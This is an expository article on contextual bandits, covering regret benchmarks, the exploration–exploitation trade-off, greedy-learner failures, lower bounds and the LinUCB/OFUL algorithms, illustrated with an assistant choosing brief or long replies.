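# Contextual bandits: repeated decisions under partial feedback, and their use in studying AI systems

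## What is a contextual bandit?

A contextual bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under incomplete information. In each round, a decision-maker called the learner, usually an algorithm, sees a description of the situation, picks one of several actions, and receives a reward that measures how good that action was. It does not see the rewards that the other actions would have earned. The learner aims to collect as much reward as possible over many rounds, and the rewards it earns while learning which action suits which situation count toward that total.

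The name comes from gambling. A "one-armed bandit" is a slot machine, and a gambler with a "multi-armed bandit" problem faces a row of machines that look alike but pay differently, and must decide which ones to play and how often. Many papers still call an action an "arm". "Contextual" means that the learner sees relevant information before it chooses. A news site has some information about the visitor before it picks a headline, a doctor reads the patient's history before prescribing, and an AI assistant has the user's request before it answers. Because of this last case, contextual bandits appear in research on AI systems that learn from people's reactions.

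### The protocol

Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, sets the model out as a loop over rounds $t = 1, 2, \ldots, T$, where $T$, the total number of rounds, is the horizon. Each round has three steps:

1. A context $x_t$ arrives and the learner observes it.
2. The learner picks an action $a_t$ from $K$ options.
3. The learner receives a reward $r_t$, a number between 0 and 1, for the action it took.

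The reward can be random, but its expected value for action $a$ in context $x$, written $\mu(a \mid x)$, is the same in every round. An action's expected reward can therefore change from round to round only if the context changes.

Langford and Zhang, in *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*, a conference paper of 2007, give an equivalent picture that makes the missing information easier to see. At the start of a round the world draws a context together with a full list of rewards, one for each action. It announces the context. The learner chooses, and the world uncovers a single entry of the list. This is partial feedback, also called bandit feedback. (Usage varies: Slivkins keeps "partial feedback" for in-between cases, such as a shop that makes a sale at one price and can infer that it would have made the sale at any lower price.)

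A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that maps each context to an action or to probabilities over actions. The learner differs from a policy because it revises its rule as rewards come in, so its choice in round $t$ depends on the current context and on everything it has observed so far.

Many learners choose actions partly at random. The probability with which the learner chose the action it took, $p_t(a_t)$, is called the propensity of that choice. Anyone who later wants to estimate from the log how well a different policy would have done will need the recorded propensities.

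### An assistant with two ways of answering

Suppose an assistant receives two kinds of request, quick questions and requests for advice, equally often. It can answer briefly or at length. The reward is 1 if the user approves of the reply and 0 otherwise. The chances of approval are these:

| | Quick question | Advice request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Long answer | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

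With two contexts and two actions, there are four deterministic policies. Always answering briefly earns an average of $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$ per round, and always answering at length also earns 0.6. Matching the style to the request earns $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.75$, and doing the opposite earns 0.45. Ignoring the context therefore earns 0.15 less per round than matching the style to the request, or about 150 fewer approvals per thousand requests.

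The assistant starts with no estimates of these numbers. If its first few hundred answers are all brief, it will have decent estimates of the 0.8 and the 0.4 but no evidence about long answers. The 0.4 for brief answers to advice requests is low, but long answers might score even lower.

A learner that cannot see the type of request can try both styles and will correctly conclude that they are equally good on average. More data does not help, because only a policy that conditions on the request can obtain the 0.15.

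### Three neighbouring problems

In supervised learning, the standard way to train a classifier, the learner has the right answer for each example and can score every possible response against it. In a full-feedback version of the bandit protocol, the learner would see all $K$ rewards after each choice. Slivkins points out that a stored set of such rounds is an ordinary classification problem, with contexts as examples and actions as labels, each label carrying its own reward. One could use the data to compute exactly what any policy would have earned on those rounds, including a policy devised after the data was collected. For the assistant, full feedback would require each user to read and rate both a brief and a long reply.

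Learning is slower when a system sees the reward only for the action it chose, as in robot-assisted feeding. *Leveraging Post Hoc Context for Faster Learning in Bandit Settings* (Gordon, Roychowdhury and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that picks up bites of food for people who cannot feed themselves. The context is an image of the food, the actions are six ways of picking it up, and the feedback is success or failure. If the robot fails with a slice of banana, it does not learn which of the other five ways would have worked. An earlier bandit method failed about 10 times in 25 attempts before finding the best way to pick up a new food. Gordon and colleagues added force readings taken during the attempt, which give information about the food whichever action the robot chose, and the robot failed 21% less often over 64 attempts on unfamiliar foods.

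A second difference from supervised learning is that a bandit learner creates its own dataset by acting, while a supervised learner usually gets its dataset up front. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) give the example of a doctor who sees the effects of the treatments they prescribe but not of those they withhold. If the doctor stops prescribing a drug, they get no new data on its effects.

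The plain multi-armed bandit has the same feedback but no useful context. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treats it as the special case of a contextual bandit in which the user and the set of actions are the same in every round.

*A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (Zhou, 2015) distinguishes contextual bandits from full reinforcement learning by whether actions change the state of the world. In full reinforcement learning, they can. For example, a robot that turns left makes its next decision from a new position. A reward may then be due to something the learner did twenty steps earlier, and it has to work out which step led to the reward. In a contextual bandit, actions don't change the state, so each round is like a reinforcement learning task that lasts one step.

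| Problem | Does the learner see a context? | Which rewards does it see? | Do its actions change later situations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Yes | All of them | No |
| Multi-armed bandit | No | The chosen action's | No |
| Contextual bandit | Yes | The chosen action's | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes (the state) | The chosen action's | Yes |

### Regret

A learner that gets 600 approvals in a thousand rounds may have done very well or poorly, depending on how many were possible. Theorists therefore measure a learner by its regret, which is how much less reward it received over $T$ rounds than a stated benchmark would have.

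The simplest benchmark is the best fixed action. Suppose contexts come from some distribution $D$. Then action $a$ earns $\mu(a) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\mu(a \mid x)]$ a round on average, and regret against the best fixed action is

$$R_{\text{fixed}}(T) = T \max_a \mu(a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right].$$

The more demanding benchmark is the best policy in a given set $\Pi$, which the literature calls a policy class. A policy earns $\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\mu(\pi(x) \mid x)]$ a round, and regret becomes

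$$R_{\Pi}(T) = T \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \mu(\pi) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right].$$

Over 1,000 rounds, the assistant that always answers briefly has a regret of zero against the best fixed action and 150 against the best of the four policies. An assistant that matched style to request from the first round would have a regret of zero against the best policy and minus 150 against the best fixed action. A regret figure therefore means very little unless the reader knows the benchmark, and Zhou gives readers of the literature much the same warning.

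With only a handful of contexts, we can compare the learner with the best possible policy, but with many contexts we need to restrict the comparison to a class of policies. The number of deterministic policies is $K$ raised to the number of contexts. If 20 yes-or-no features describe each request, there are about a million possible contexts, and with two styles of answer there are 2 to the power of about a million policies. Most contexts will never come up twice, so the learner has to apply what it learns in one context to others. The policy class determines how it can do this. Slivkins's typical examples are decision trees and rules that score each action by a weighted combination of features and choose the highest-scoring one.

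Regret leaves out the gap between the best policy in the class and the best policy overall. If $\Pi$ contains only "always brief" and "always long", the assistant can have zero regret and still fall 0.15 a round short of the best policy overall. Theorists hope to prove that an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

### Where the contexts come from

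These formulas rely on contexts being independent draws from one distribution. Langford and Zhang assume this, and it suits their application, placing advertisements on web pages, because each page visit is roughly a random draw that the advertiser does not control.

Slivkins's basic protocol makes a weaker assumption, that an "oblivious adversary" picks the contexts. The sequence can be anything, including the worst one for the learner, as long as it does not depend on the learner's choices. Since there is no distribution to average over, the benchmark is the best policy's total expected reward on the contexts that occurred, $\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_t \mu(\pi(x_t) \mid x_t)$.

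The difference matters most when the policy class is small. Suppose the mix of requests shifts so that nine in ten are for advice. Matching style to request remains the best policy, because it takes the better action in each context separately, and it now earns 0.71. Always answering at length rises to 0.68 and always answering briefly falls to 0.44, though the two were tied before the shift. For a learner restricted to those two policies, the earlier data would now be a poor basis for choosing between them, even though the users' tastes had not changed.

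In an even harder setting, an adversary may control the rewards. Then $\mu(a \mid x)$ is no longer fixed, and a different family of algorithms is used. The best known is Exp4, which makes no assumptions about the world, according to Langford and Zhang.

### From clinical trials to news pages

Contextual bandits were studied before they had that name. *From Ads to Interventions*, a survey of contextual bandits in mobile health, traces the first paper to the statistician Michael Woodroofe, who wrote it in 1979 with clinical trials as the motivating application. *Woodroofe's One-Armed Bandit Problem Revisited* (Goldenshluger and Zeevi, 2009) restates the set-up. There are two options, say an established treatment with known results and a new one. Before each decision the experimenter sees a covariate $X$ (the statistician's word for a context), such as the patient's age or the severity of the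 disease. The new treatment's expected reward, relative to the established one, is $X - \theta$, where $\theta$ is unknown. An experimenter who knew $\theta$ would give the new treatment exactly when $X$ exceeded it.

Woodroofe found that a myopic rule, which follows the current estimate of $\theta$ and never experiments deliberately, is close to optimal when future patients count almost as much as present ones. This result is surprising for a bandit problem, and it depends on the assumptions. The unknown $\theta$ lay in an interval while the covariate could take any value on the real line, so the new treatment was clearly better for some patients whatever the value of $\theta$, and treating them supplied the data. In a worst-case analysis, Goldenshluger and Zeevi could not show that the myopic rule was optimal, and in their simulations it did worse than two rules that sometimes try the uncertain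 option even when the current estimate favors the other.

For decades the problem was called "bandits with covariates," "bandits with side information," or "associative reinforcement learning." *From Ads to Interventions* credits Langford and Zhang with the term "contextual bandits" and dates it to 2008, the year of the printed proceedings. By then the applications had moved to the internet.

In an example that many later papers cite, Li and colleagues treated the choice of a story for a module on Yahoo's front page as a contextual bandit, with features of the user and the article as context and a click as the reward. They tested their algorithm by replaying a log of more than 33 million events in which the site had chosen stories at random. The algorithm drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm without context, and the advantage grew when data were scarcer. The method has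 since spread well beyond news, and Foster and Rakhlin list Uber, Adyen and Expedia among the companies with documented deployments.

### What the model assumes

The three-step protocol is short partly because it takes a good deal for granted. Four assumptions matter most when the rewards come from people.

- The learner sees the reward of each action it takes. For the assistant, this means that every user gives a verdict on every reply. In deployed systems the reward often arrives long after the action, and Slivkins notes that it may get lost on the way or end up attached to the wrong decision.
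- The reward measures what matters. The mathematics takes $r_t$ as given, and approval is only loosely related to whether an answer was correct or did the user any good. Slivkins calls the metric that an application uses "a convenient proxy for the long-term objective".
- Mistakes are recoverable. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst possible choice costs at most one unit, and the next round starts afresh. An error that ends the run, or does more harm than a thousand good rounds can make up for, has no place in the formula for regret.
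- Choices do not change later contexts or people. The assistant's replies today affect neither which requests arrive tomorrow nor how users will judge the answers, so the 0.8 in the table is still 0.8 in the last round. Engineers can cope with slow outside change by retraining often on recent data. If long answers gradually teach users to prefer long answers, however, the learner is causing the change itself, and regret as defined above does not count the effect.

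## Why must a learner explore, and what does exploring cost?

Even when all four assumptions hold, a learner can settle permanently on the wrong action. The simplest example is a greedy learner, which tries each action once and then always takes the one with the highest average reward so far. After those first trials it never explores, meaning it never chooses an action partly to learn from the outcome.

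### How a greedy learner gets stuck

A learner that always takes the action with the higher estimated reward can get stuck on the worse one, even with only two actions and no contexts. In this example, the steady action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the learner is given this value in advance. The risky action gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.2 higher, but the learner has to estimate that average from trials. It first tries the risky action once. With probability 0.3 it receives 0, so its estimate for the risky action is 0. It then takes the steady action in every later round, because only another trial of the risky action could change that estimate. Each of those rounds loses 0.2 in expected reward, so expected regret over $T$ rounds is at least about $0.3 \times 0.2 \times T = 0.06T$.

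The learner can still drop the risky action after a good first result. For example, if the action gives a reward of 1 and then 0 twice, its average falls to a third and the learner drops it. If ties go to the risky action, the learner drops it as soon as its zeros outnumber its ones. By the gambler's-ruin formula, the chance of this ever happening is $0.3/0.7$, or about 43%, which puts the long-run regret closer to $0.086T$.

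A greedy learner that overrates an action keeps taking it, sees the disappointing rewards and lowers its estimate. But if it underrates an action, it stops collecting the data that could correct the estimate. Foster and Rakhlin therefore attribute this failure of greedy learning to partial feedback. With full feedback, all the learner's estimates would improve whatever it chose, and being greedy would be fine.

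The assistant from the earlier example can fail in the same way, even if it keeps separate averages for each type of request. Its first brief answer to an advice request wins approval with probability 0.4, and its first long one fails to win approval with probability 0.3, so both happen 12% of the time. When they do, the average for long answers is zero and the average for brief answers always stays above zero. The assistant therefore never gives long advice again, and from then on it loses 0.3 approvals per advice request on average.

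A few test runs may not reveal that a greedy learner can fail. In an example from *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), the learner has no regret after its first trials in 81% of runs, but it misses the better action in at least 1%, so its average regret still grows linearly. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proved that greedy failure is general in problems with two actions, and its authors knew of no earlier result of that kind. The paper also showed that widening a fixed margin of optimism can make failure much rarer but can't reduce its probability to zero.

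A learner that fits a model to the rewards can still get stuck on a suboptimal action if it doesn't explore. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) analyses "decoy" actions. A decoy looks best under a false model that predicts the decoy's reward correctly. A learner using that model keeps taking the decoy and getting the reward it expected, so it never sees evidence that the model is wrong.

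### Setting rounds aside for trials

The obvious remedy is to schedule some exploration. An explore-then-commit learner first tries each action $n$ times, whatever the results. It then takes the action with the higher average reward in all remaining rounds, but choosing $n$ is hard.

With two actions, $n$ rounds of the trial phase go to the worse one, at a cost of at most 1 each. After $n$ trials an average is typically within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the true mean. If the learner then commits to the wrong action, the two means must have been close, since otherwise errors of that size could not have reversed their order. A wrong commitment therefore costs at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$ a round, or $T/\sqrt{n}$ in total. Ignoring constants,

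$$\text{regret} \lesssim n + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

More trials raise the first term and lower the second. The terms are equal when $n^{3/2} = T$, so the learner should try each action about $T^{2/3}$ times, and its regret is also of order $T^{2/3}$. For $T = 10{,}000$, this gives 464 trials of each action and a regret bound of $464 + 464 = 928$. With 100 trials of each, the bound is $100 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}100$, and with 2,500 it is $2{,}500 + 200 = 2{,}700$.

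Slivkins gives the full regret bound for $K$ actions as a constant multiple of $T^{2/3}(K \log T)^{1/3}$, where the logarithm accounts for the small chance that some average is unusually far from its true value. Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, which greedy learning does not guarantee.

Explore-then-commit performs badly throughout its trial phase, and two related algorithms spread the trials out. In each round, epsilon-greedy picks an action at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and acts greedily otherwise. A constant $\varepsilon$ still gives linear regret. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the two actions above, 5% of rounds go to the steady action by chance, which adds $0.01T$ to the regret. If $\varepsilon$ instead shrinks in proportion to $t^{-1/3}$, the learner makes on the order of $t^{2/3}$ random choices by round $t$ and gets the same $T^{2/3}$ rate without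 knowing $T$ in advance. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) acknowledges that a constant $\varepsilon$ has only a linear guarantee, but uses constant values in its experiments because an earlier empirical study had found no practical advantage in decreasing ones.

Epoch-greedy, the algorithm in Langford and Zhang's 2007 paper, applies the same idea to policies. Each epoch starts with one random choice, after which the learner follows the policy that does best on all the random choices so far. After $n$ epochs the policy's error is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the learner can follow it for about $\sqrt{n}$ rounds before the expected loss adds up to 1, the most it could have lost on the random choice. Over $n$ epochs, regret is of order $n$ and the number of rounds $T$ is of order $n^{3/2}$, so regret is again proportional to $T^{2/3}$.

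### The square-root limit

How much a cleverer learner can improve on $T^{2/3}$ depends on how many trials it needs to tell two actions apart. Suppose their mean rewards differ by $\Delta$. Over $n$ trials, this gap shifts the total reward by $n\Delta$, while chance moves it by about $\sqrt{n}$. The gap can be detected reliably only when $n\Delta$ exceeds $\sqrt{n}$, which takes about $1/\Delta^2$ trials. Slivkins proves a precise version for a coin that is either fair or has mean $(1+\epsilon)/2$. Any rule that identifies the coin correctly 99% of the time in both cases needs more than $1/(4\epsilon^2)$ flips.

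There are now two ways to bound the regret. If the horizon is too short to tell the actions apart, the learner loses at most $\Delta$ in each round, or $\Delta T$ altogether. If the horizon is long enough, it has to take the worse action about $1/\Delta^2$ times, which costs $1/\Delta$. Here is what happens over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants:

| Gap Δ | Trials needed to see it | Approximate regret |
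|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 |

A learner detects a large gap quickly and loses little by missing a tiny one. The hardest case is in between, at $\Delta = 1/\sqrt{T}$, where both expressions equal $\sqrt{T}$. No learner can keep its regret below order $\sqrt{T}$ on every problem.

With $K$ actions the limit rises to $\sqrt{KT}$. Foster and Rakhlin's proof starts with any algorithm and a problem in which one action is slightly better than the rest. If the algorithm often chooses other actions, it already has high regret. If it doesn't, at least one of those other actions gets no more than about $T/K$ trials. The proof then changes the problem so that this rarely tried action is the best, by an amount too small to detect in so few trials. The algorithm will behave almost as before, so it will still choose a worse action in most rounds. An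 undetectable gap can be as large as $\sqrt{K/T}$, and losing that much in most of $T$ rounds adds up to $\sqrt{KT}$.

For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the rates are about 464 for explore-then-commit and 100 for the lower limit. At a million rounds they are 10,000 and 1,000. A learner that fixes its exploration in advance can't guarantee a better rate than $T^{2/3}$, a result Slivkins leaves as an exercise to prove. If it plans many trials, it wastes them when one action is much worse than the other, and if it plans few, it may commit to the wrong action when the two are close. Learners that drop or revisit actions based on the rewards they see can reach the square-root rate, up to logarithmic factors.

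### Regret on one fixed problem

The square-root limit is a worst-case result, and its worst case changes with $T$, because a longer horizon calls for a smaller gap. If we fix the problem and let $T$ grow, regret can be far lower. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins found how much lower. Write $\mu^*$ for the best mean reward and $\Delta(a) = \mu^* - \mu(a)$ for the gap of action $a$. For rewards of 0 or 1 and large $T$, regret is at least about

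$$\left(\sum_{a:\,\Delta(a) > 0} \frac{\Delta(a)}{\mathrm{KL}(\mu(a), \mu^*)}\right) \ln T.$$

The denominator measures how easily data from action $a$ can show that its mean isn't $\mu^*$. For success probabilities $p$ and $q$, it is $\mathrm{KL}(p,q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$, which is roughly proportional to the squared gap when the gap is small. Each inferior action therefore contributes an amount of order $\ln T/\Delta(a)$.

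For the assistant's advice requests, long answers have an approval probability of 0.7 and brief ones have 0.4. The formula gives about 48 brief answers and 14 lost approvals by the 10,000th advice request, and about 72 brief answers and 22 lost approvals by the millionth. The learner can never stop checking, but it can check less and less often, because the chance that a good action still looks bad falls exponentially with the number of trials. A number of trials proportional to $\ln T$ is enough to make that chance negligible over $T$ rounds.

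Lai and Robbins's bound covers only algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$ on every problem. This restriction is needed because an algorithm that always takes the first action has zero regret when that action is the best, although its regret is linear otherwise.

Which bound is more useful depends on what the designer knows. The logarithmic bound suits a long run on a problem where the actions clearly differ. It is of little use for a short run in which the actions might be nearly equal, because dividing by a tiny gap makes the bound very large.

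### Why contexts need structure

The direct way to handle $M$ contexts is to run a separate bandit algorithm for each. With a good algorithm, the total regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{KMT}$, which is below the trivial bound of $T$ only once $T$ exceeds $KM$. For the assistant, 20 yes-or-no features give about a million contexts, so with two styles of answer this takes about two million rounds. If contexts never repeat and their rewards are unrelated, data from earlier rounds doesn't help the learner choose.

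If the benchmark is instead the best policy in a class of $N$ policies, the best guaranteed regret is of order

$$\sqrt{KT \log N}.$$

This bound does not depend on the number of contexts, and it depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm, because the policies share data. If the assistant gives a long answer to some request, the user's reaction is evidence about every policy that would have done the same. A learner that treated each policy as a separate action would ignore this shared evidence, and its regret would be of order $\sqrt{NT}$. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{KT\log N}$ is about 372 for a thousand policies and 526 for a million. Treating the policies as separate actions would give about 3,162 for a thousand policies, and for a million the bound would exceed the number of rounds.

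Slivkins cites a lower bound that matches this rate up to a factor of $\sqrt{\log K}$. The rate is also consistent with the earlier pessimistic conclusion about unstructured contexts. If every possible policy is allowed, then $N = K^M$ and $\log N = M \log K$, so the bound again depends on the number of contexts, $M$. Exp4 attains the rate but takes time proportional to $N$ in each round, so computation is the main obstacle for large policy sets.

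### When greedy learning works

Exploration is hard to defend when each round involves a different person. A doctor who explores gives a patient a treatment that currently looks worse, for the benefit of later patients. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to ask when a greedy learner would succeed without exploring.

One favourable case is a varied population. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, studied two actions whose expected rewards are linear in the context: action $a$ earns $X^\top \beta_a$ on average, where $X$ lists the person's features and $\beta_a$ is unknown. Contexts are bounded, independent draws from one distribution. The authors' main condition, covariate diversity, requires a constant $\lambda_0 > 0$ such that for every vector $u$

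$$\lambda_{\min}\!\left(\mathbb{E}\left[XX^\top\, \mathbf{1}\{X^\top u \ge 0\}\right]\right) \ge \lambda_0.$$

$\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue, and it is positive only if the contexts vary in every direction. The vector $u$ can be read as the difference between the learner's two coefficient estimates. The greedy learner takes one action when $X^\top u$ is positive and the other when it is negative. Under the condition, however wrong the estimates are, each action looks better for some people, and those people differ enough to reveal all of that action's coefficients. The learner therefore gets the information it needs from new arrivals without deliberately exploring, much as it did from patients who clearly suited the new treatment in Woodroofe's 1979 model.

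Bastani and colleagues also use a margin condition, which limits how many people are close to a tie. Under this condition, the probability that the two expected rewards differ by a positive amount no greater than $\kappa$ is at most a constant times $\kappa$. Under both conditions, the regret of greedy learning grows like $\log T$, the best possible rate in this setting. Without the margin condition, greedy learning still converges, but its regret can grow as fast as $\sqrt{T}$.

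Diversity is a demanding requirement. It rules out a baseline term that is the same for everyone, because the learner's estimates could then make one action look worse for the whole population, and nobody would receive it. The two-context assistant similarly fails the requirement, because reactions to quick questions give the learner no information about advice.

Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, replaced the assumption of independent contexts. In their model each action comes with its own feature vector, an adversary chooses the vectors, and random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ then shifts every feature. The outcome depends on whether the actions share one coefficient vector:

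- If they do, every reward is informative about every action. Greedy learning needs no initial data, and its regret is of order $\sqrt{Td}/\sigma^2$ up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features.
- If each action has its own coefficients, the learner needs a "warm start", a batch of initial examples for each action. Without enough of them, there are problems on which regret grows linearly with constant probability.

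The size of the warm start depends on the noise, the number of features and actions, and the size of the coefficients, but not on $T$. Over a long horizon, it is therefore much shorter than the trial phase of explore-then-commit. However, the regret bound grows quickly as contexts vary less. Dividing $\sigma$ by ten multiplies the bound by a hundred.

Having many actions can also help, because if one good action is unlucky on its first trial, the learner can still try others that are nearly as good. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* calls this "free" exploration.

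Tests on real data suggest that conditions often favour greedy learning. Bastani and colleagues cite a study by Bietti and colleagues, who compared bandit algorithms on 524 public datasets and found that greedy learning beat a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400. The designer of a new system may still be unsure which kind of problem it will face. For this situation, Bastani and colleagues propose Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts out greedy and uses the contexts and rewards it has seen to test whether its estimates are converging at the expected rate. If they aren't, it switches to a standard exploring algorithm. The test fails when some action has not been tried on varied enough cases, so the people running the system can also decide then whether to explore that action or give it up.

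## How do the standard linear algorithms work, and what do they guarantee?

Exp4 comes close to the best possible regret for a large set of policies, but its running time grows with the number of policies. The standard linear algorithms are much faster because they assume a formula for the reward. In round $t$ the learner describes each action $a$ by a vector $x_{t,a}$ of $d$ known numbers, its features, which can combine facts about the context and the action. The expected reward is the inner product of these features with an unknown vector $\theta$:

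$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid x_{t,a}] = x_{t,a}^\top \theta = \sum_{i=1}^{d} x_{t,a,i}\,\theta_i.$$

The vector $\theta$ is the same for every round and action. Each reward is therefore evidence about actions the learner has never taken, and the learner has to estimate only $d$ numbers, however many contexts there are.

The theory relies on realizability, the assumption that the learner's set of reward models contains the true one. Here it means that some $\theta$ makes the formula exactly right. For the assistant with two kinds of request and two styles of answer, the assumption holds if each of the four combinations has its own yes-or-no feature, because $\theta$ can then be the list of approval rates, $(0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7)$. But with this coding, the learner can't use observations of one combination to estimate the approval rate of another, so with a million contexts the designer needs features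 that many requests have in common.

### LinUCB

LinUCB, the algorithm Li and colleagues developed and used in their news-page experiment, chooses which actions to try based partly on how uncertain its reward estimates are, whereas explore-then-commit fixes its trials in advance. LinUCB adds a bonus for uncertainty to each action's estimated reward and takes the action with the largest sum. Each sum is an upper confidence bound (the "UCB" in the name), a value that the action's true expected reward probably doesn't exceed.

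In the basic version each action has its own coefficient vector. Chu, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, give a version with one shared $\theta$. Write $x_s$ for the features of the action the learner took in round $s$. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The learner summarises the past in a matrix and a vector, $V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} x_s x_s^\top$ and $b_t = \sum_{s<t} r_s x_s$.
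2. It computes the ridge estimate $\hat\theta_t = V_t^{-1} b_t$. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, and the ridge parameter $\lambda > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty.
3. It gives each action the score $x_{t,a}^\top \hat\theta_t + \alpha\, u_{t,a}$, where $u_{t,a} = \sqrt{x_{t,a}^\top V_t^{-1} x_{t,a}}$.
4. It takes the action with the highest score, observes the reward and updates $V$ and $b$.

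The number $u_{t,a}$ measures how uncertain the estimate is. It is small if the learner has often taken actions with similar features, and large if the action's features point in a direction with little data. Multiplying $u_{t,a}$ by the bonus weight $\alpha$ converts it into units of reward.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$. Action A has features $(1,0)$ and has succeeded in 6 of 9 trials. Action B has features $(0,1)$ and has succeeded in 2 of 3. The matrix $V$ has 10 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $b = (6, 2)$. A third action, C, has features $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the learner has never taken it.

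| Action | Successes | Estimate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 9 | 6/10 = 0.6 | √(1/10) = 0.316 | 0.916 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 2/4 = 0.5 | √(1/4) = 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C | no trials | 0.55 | 0.296 | 0.846 |

A and B have the same success rate, two in three, but the ridge penalty pulls B's estimate further towards zero because B has fewer trials. A greedy learner with these estimates would take A, while LinUCB takes B. If B succeeds, its score rises to $0.6 + 0.447 = 1.047$ and the learner takes it again. If it fails, the score drops to 0.847 and the learner goes back to A. C has the smallest bonus even though it has never been tried, because its expected reward is the average of A's and B's, and the learner has data on both.

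Each round requires little computation. Li and colleagues report that it grows linearly with the number of actions and at most cubically with the number of features.

With a fixed bonus weight $\alpha$, the learner can still get stuck on the worse action. Suppose only A and B are on offer, and B has failed in all three of its trials, which gives it a score of 0.5. If A's true success rate is 0.6, A's score will settle near 0.6 and B will probably never get a fourth trial. This can happen even if B's true rate is 0.9, although three failures in a row would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance. To keep such a run from shutting B out permanently, $\alpha$ has to grow slowly as data comes in.

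### The confidence ellipsoid

How fast $\alpha$ must grow depends on how far $\hat\theta_t$ can be from $\theta$. Textbook error formulas for least squares assume independent observations, but a bandit learner's observations aren't independent, because each choice depends on the noise in earlier rewards. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, name several earlier papers whose proofs overlooked this dependence, including the one that introduced LinUCB.

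Their own proof needs only that the noise in each reward averages zero given everything that happened before it. They also assume that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$, and that $\theta$ has length at most $S$. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true $\theta$ satisfies

$$\sqrt{(\theta - \hat\theta_t)^\top V_t\, (\theta - \hat\theta_t)} \;\le\; \alpha_t = R\sqrt{2\log\frac{\det(V_t)^{1/2}}{\lambda^{d/2}\,\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,S$$

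in every round at once. The vectors that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around the estimate. It is narrow in directions where the learner has plenty of data and long where it has little. Its radius $\alpha_t$ is of order $\sqrt{d \log t}$.

The highest predicted reward for action $a$ over all vectors in the ellipsoid is exactly $x_{t,a}^\top\hat\theta_t + \alpha_t u_{t,a}$. An algorithm that picks the vector in the ellipsoid and the action that together give the highest predicted reward is therefore LinUCB with bonus weight $\alpha_t$. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues call this algorithm OFUL, for "optimism in the face of uncertainty linear bandit".

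In the example above, $S = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $R = 1/2$ (which is large enough for rewards of 0 or 1) give a bonus weight of about 2.56. The scores become 1.41 for A and 1.78 for B. Both exceed 1, the maximum reward, so the theoretical bonus is very conservative at this stage.

### From bonuses to regret

Suppose the ellipsoid does contain $\theta$. Let $a^*$ be the best action in round $t$ and $a_t$ the one the learner takes, with uncertainty $u_t$. Then

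$$x_{t,a^*}^\top\theta \;\le\; x_{t,a_t}^\top\hat\theta_t + \alpha_t u_t \;\le\; x_{t,a_t}^\top\theta + 2\alpha_t u_t.$$

The first inequality holds because the best action's expected reward is no higher than its score, and the learner took the action with the highest score. The second holds because the estimate for $a_t$ is off by at most $\alpha_t u_t$. So the regret in a round is at most twice the bonus. If the regret in a round is large, the estimate for the action taken must have been very uncertain, and the learner learned a lot about $\theta$ from the reward.

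The elliptical potential lemma limits how often this can happen. Taking an action multiplies the determinant of $V_t$ by exactly $1 + u_t^2$. In the example the determinant is 40, and one more trial would multiply it by 1.1 for A and by 1.25 for B. But the determinant can't grow very fast overall. If every feature vector has length at most 1 and $\lambda = 1$, it is at most $(1 + T/d)^d$ after $T$ rounds, and this gives

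$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t^2 \;\le\; 2\log\det V_{T+1} \;\le\; 2d\log\!\left(1 + \frac{T}{d}\right).$$

With a single feature that always equals 1, the squared uncertainties are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows like $\log T$. The lemma extends this to $d$ directions, each adding roughly one logarithm. With ten features and 10,000 rounds, the squared uncertainties add up to at most 138. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the uncertainties then add up to at most $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 138}$, or about 1,175, so they average at most about 0.12 per round.

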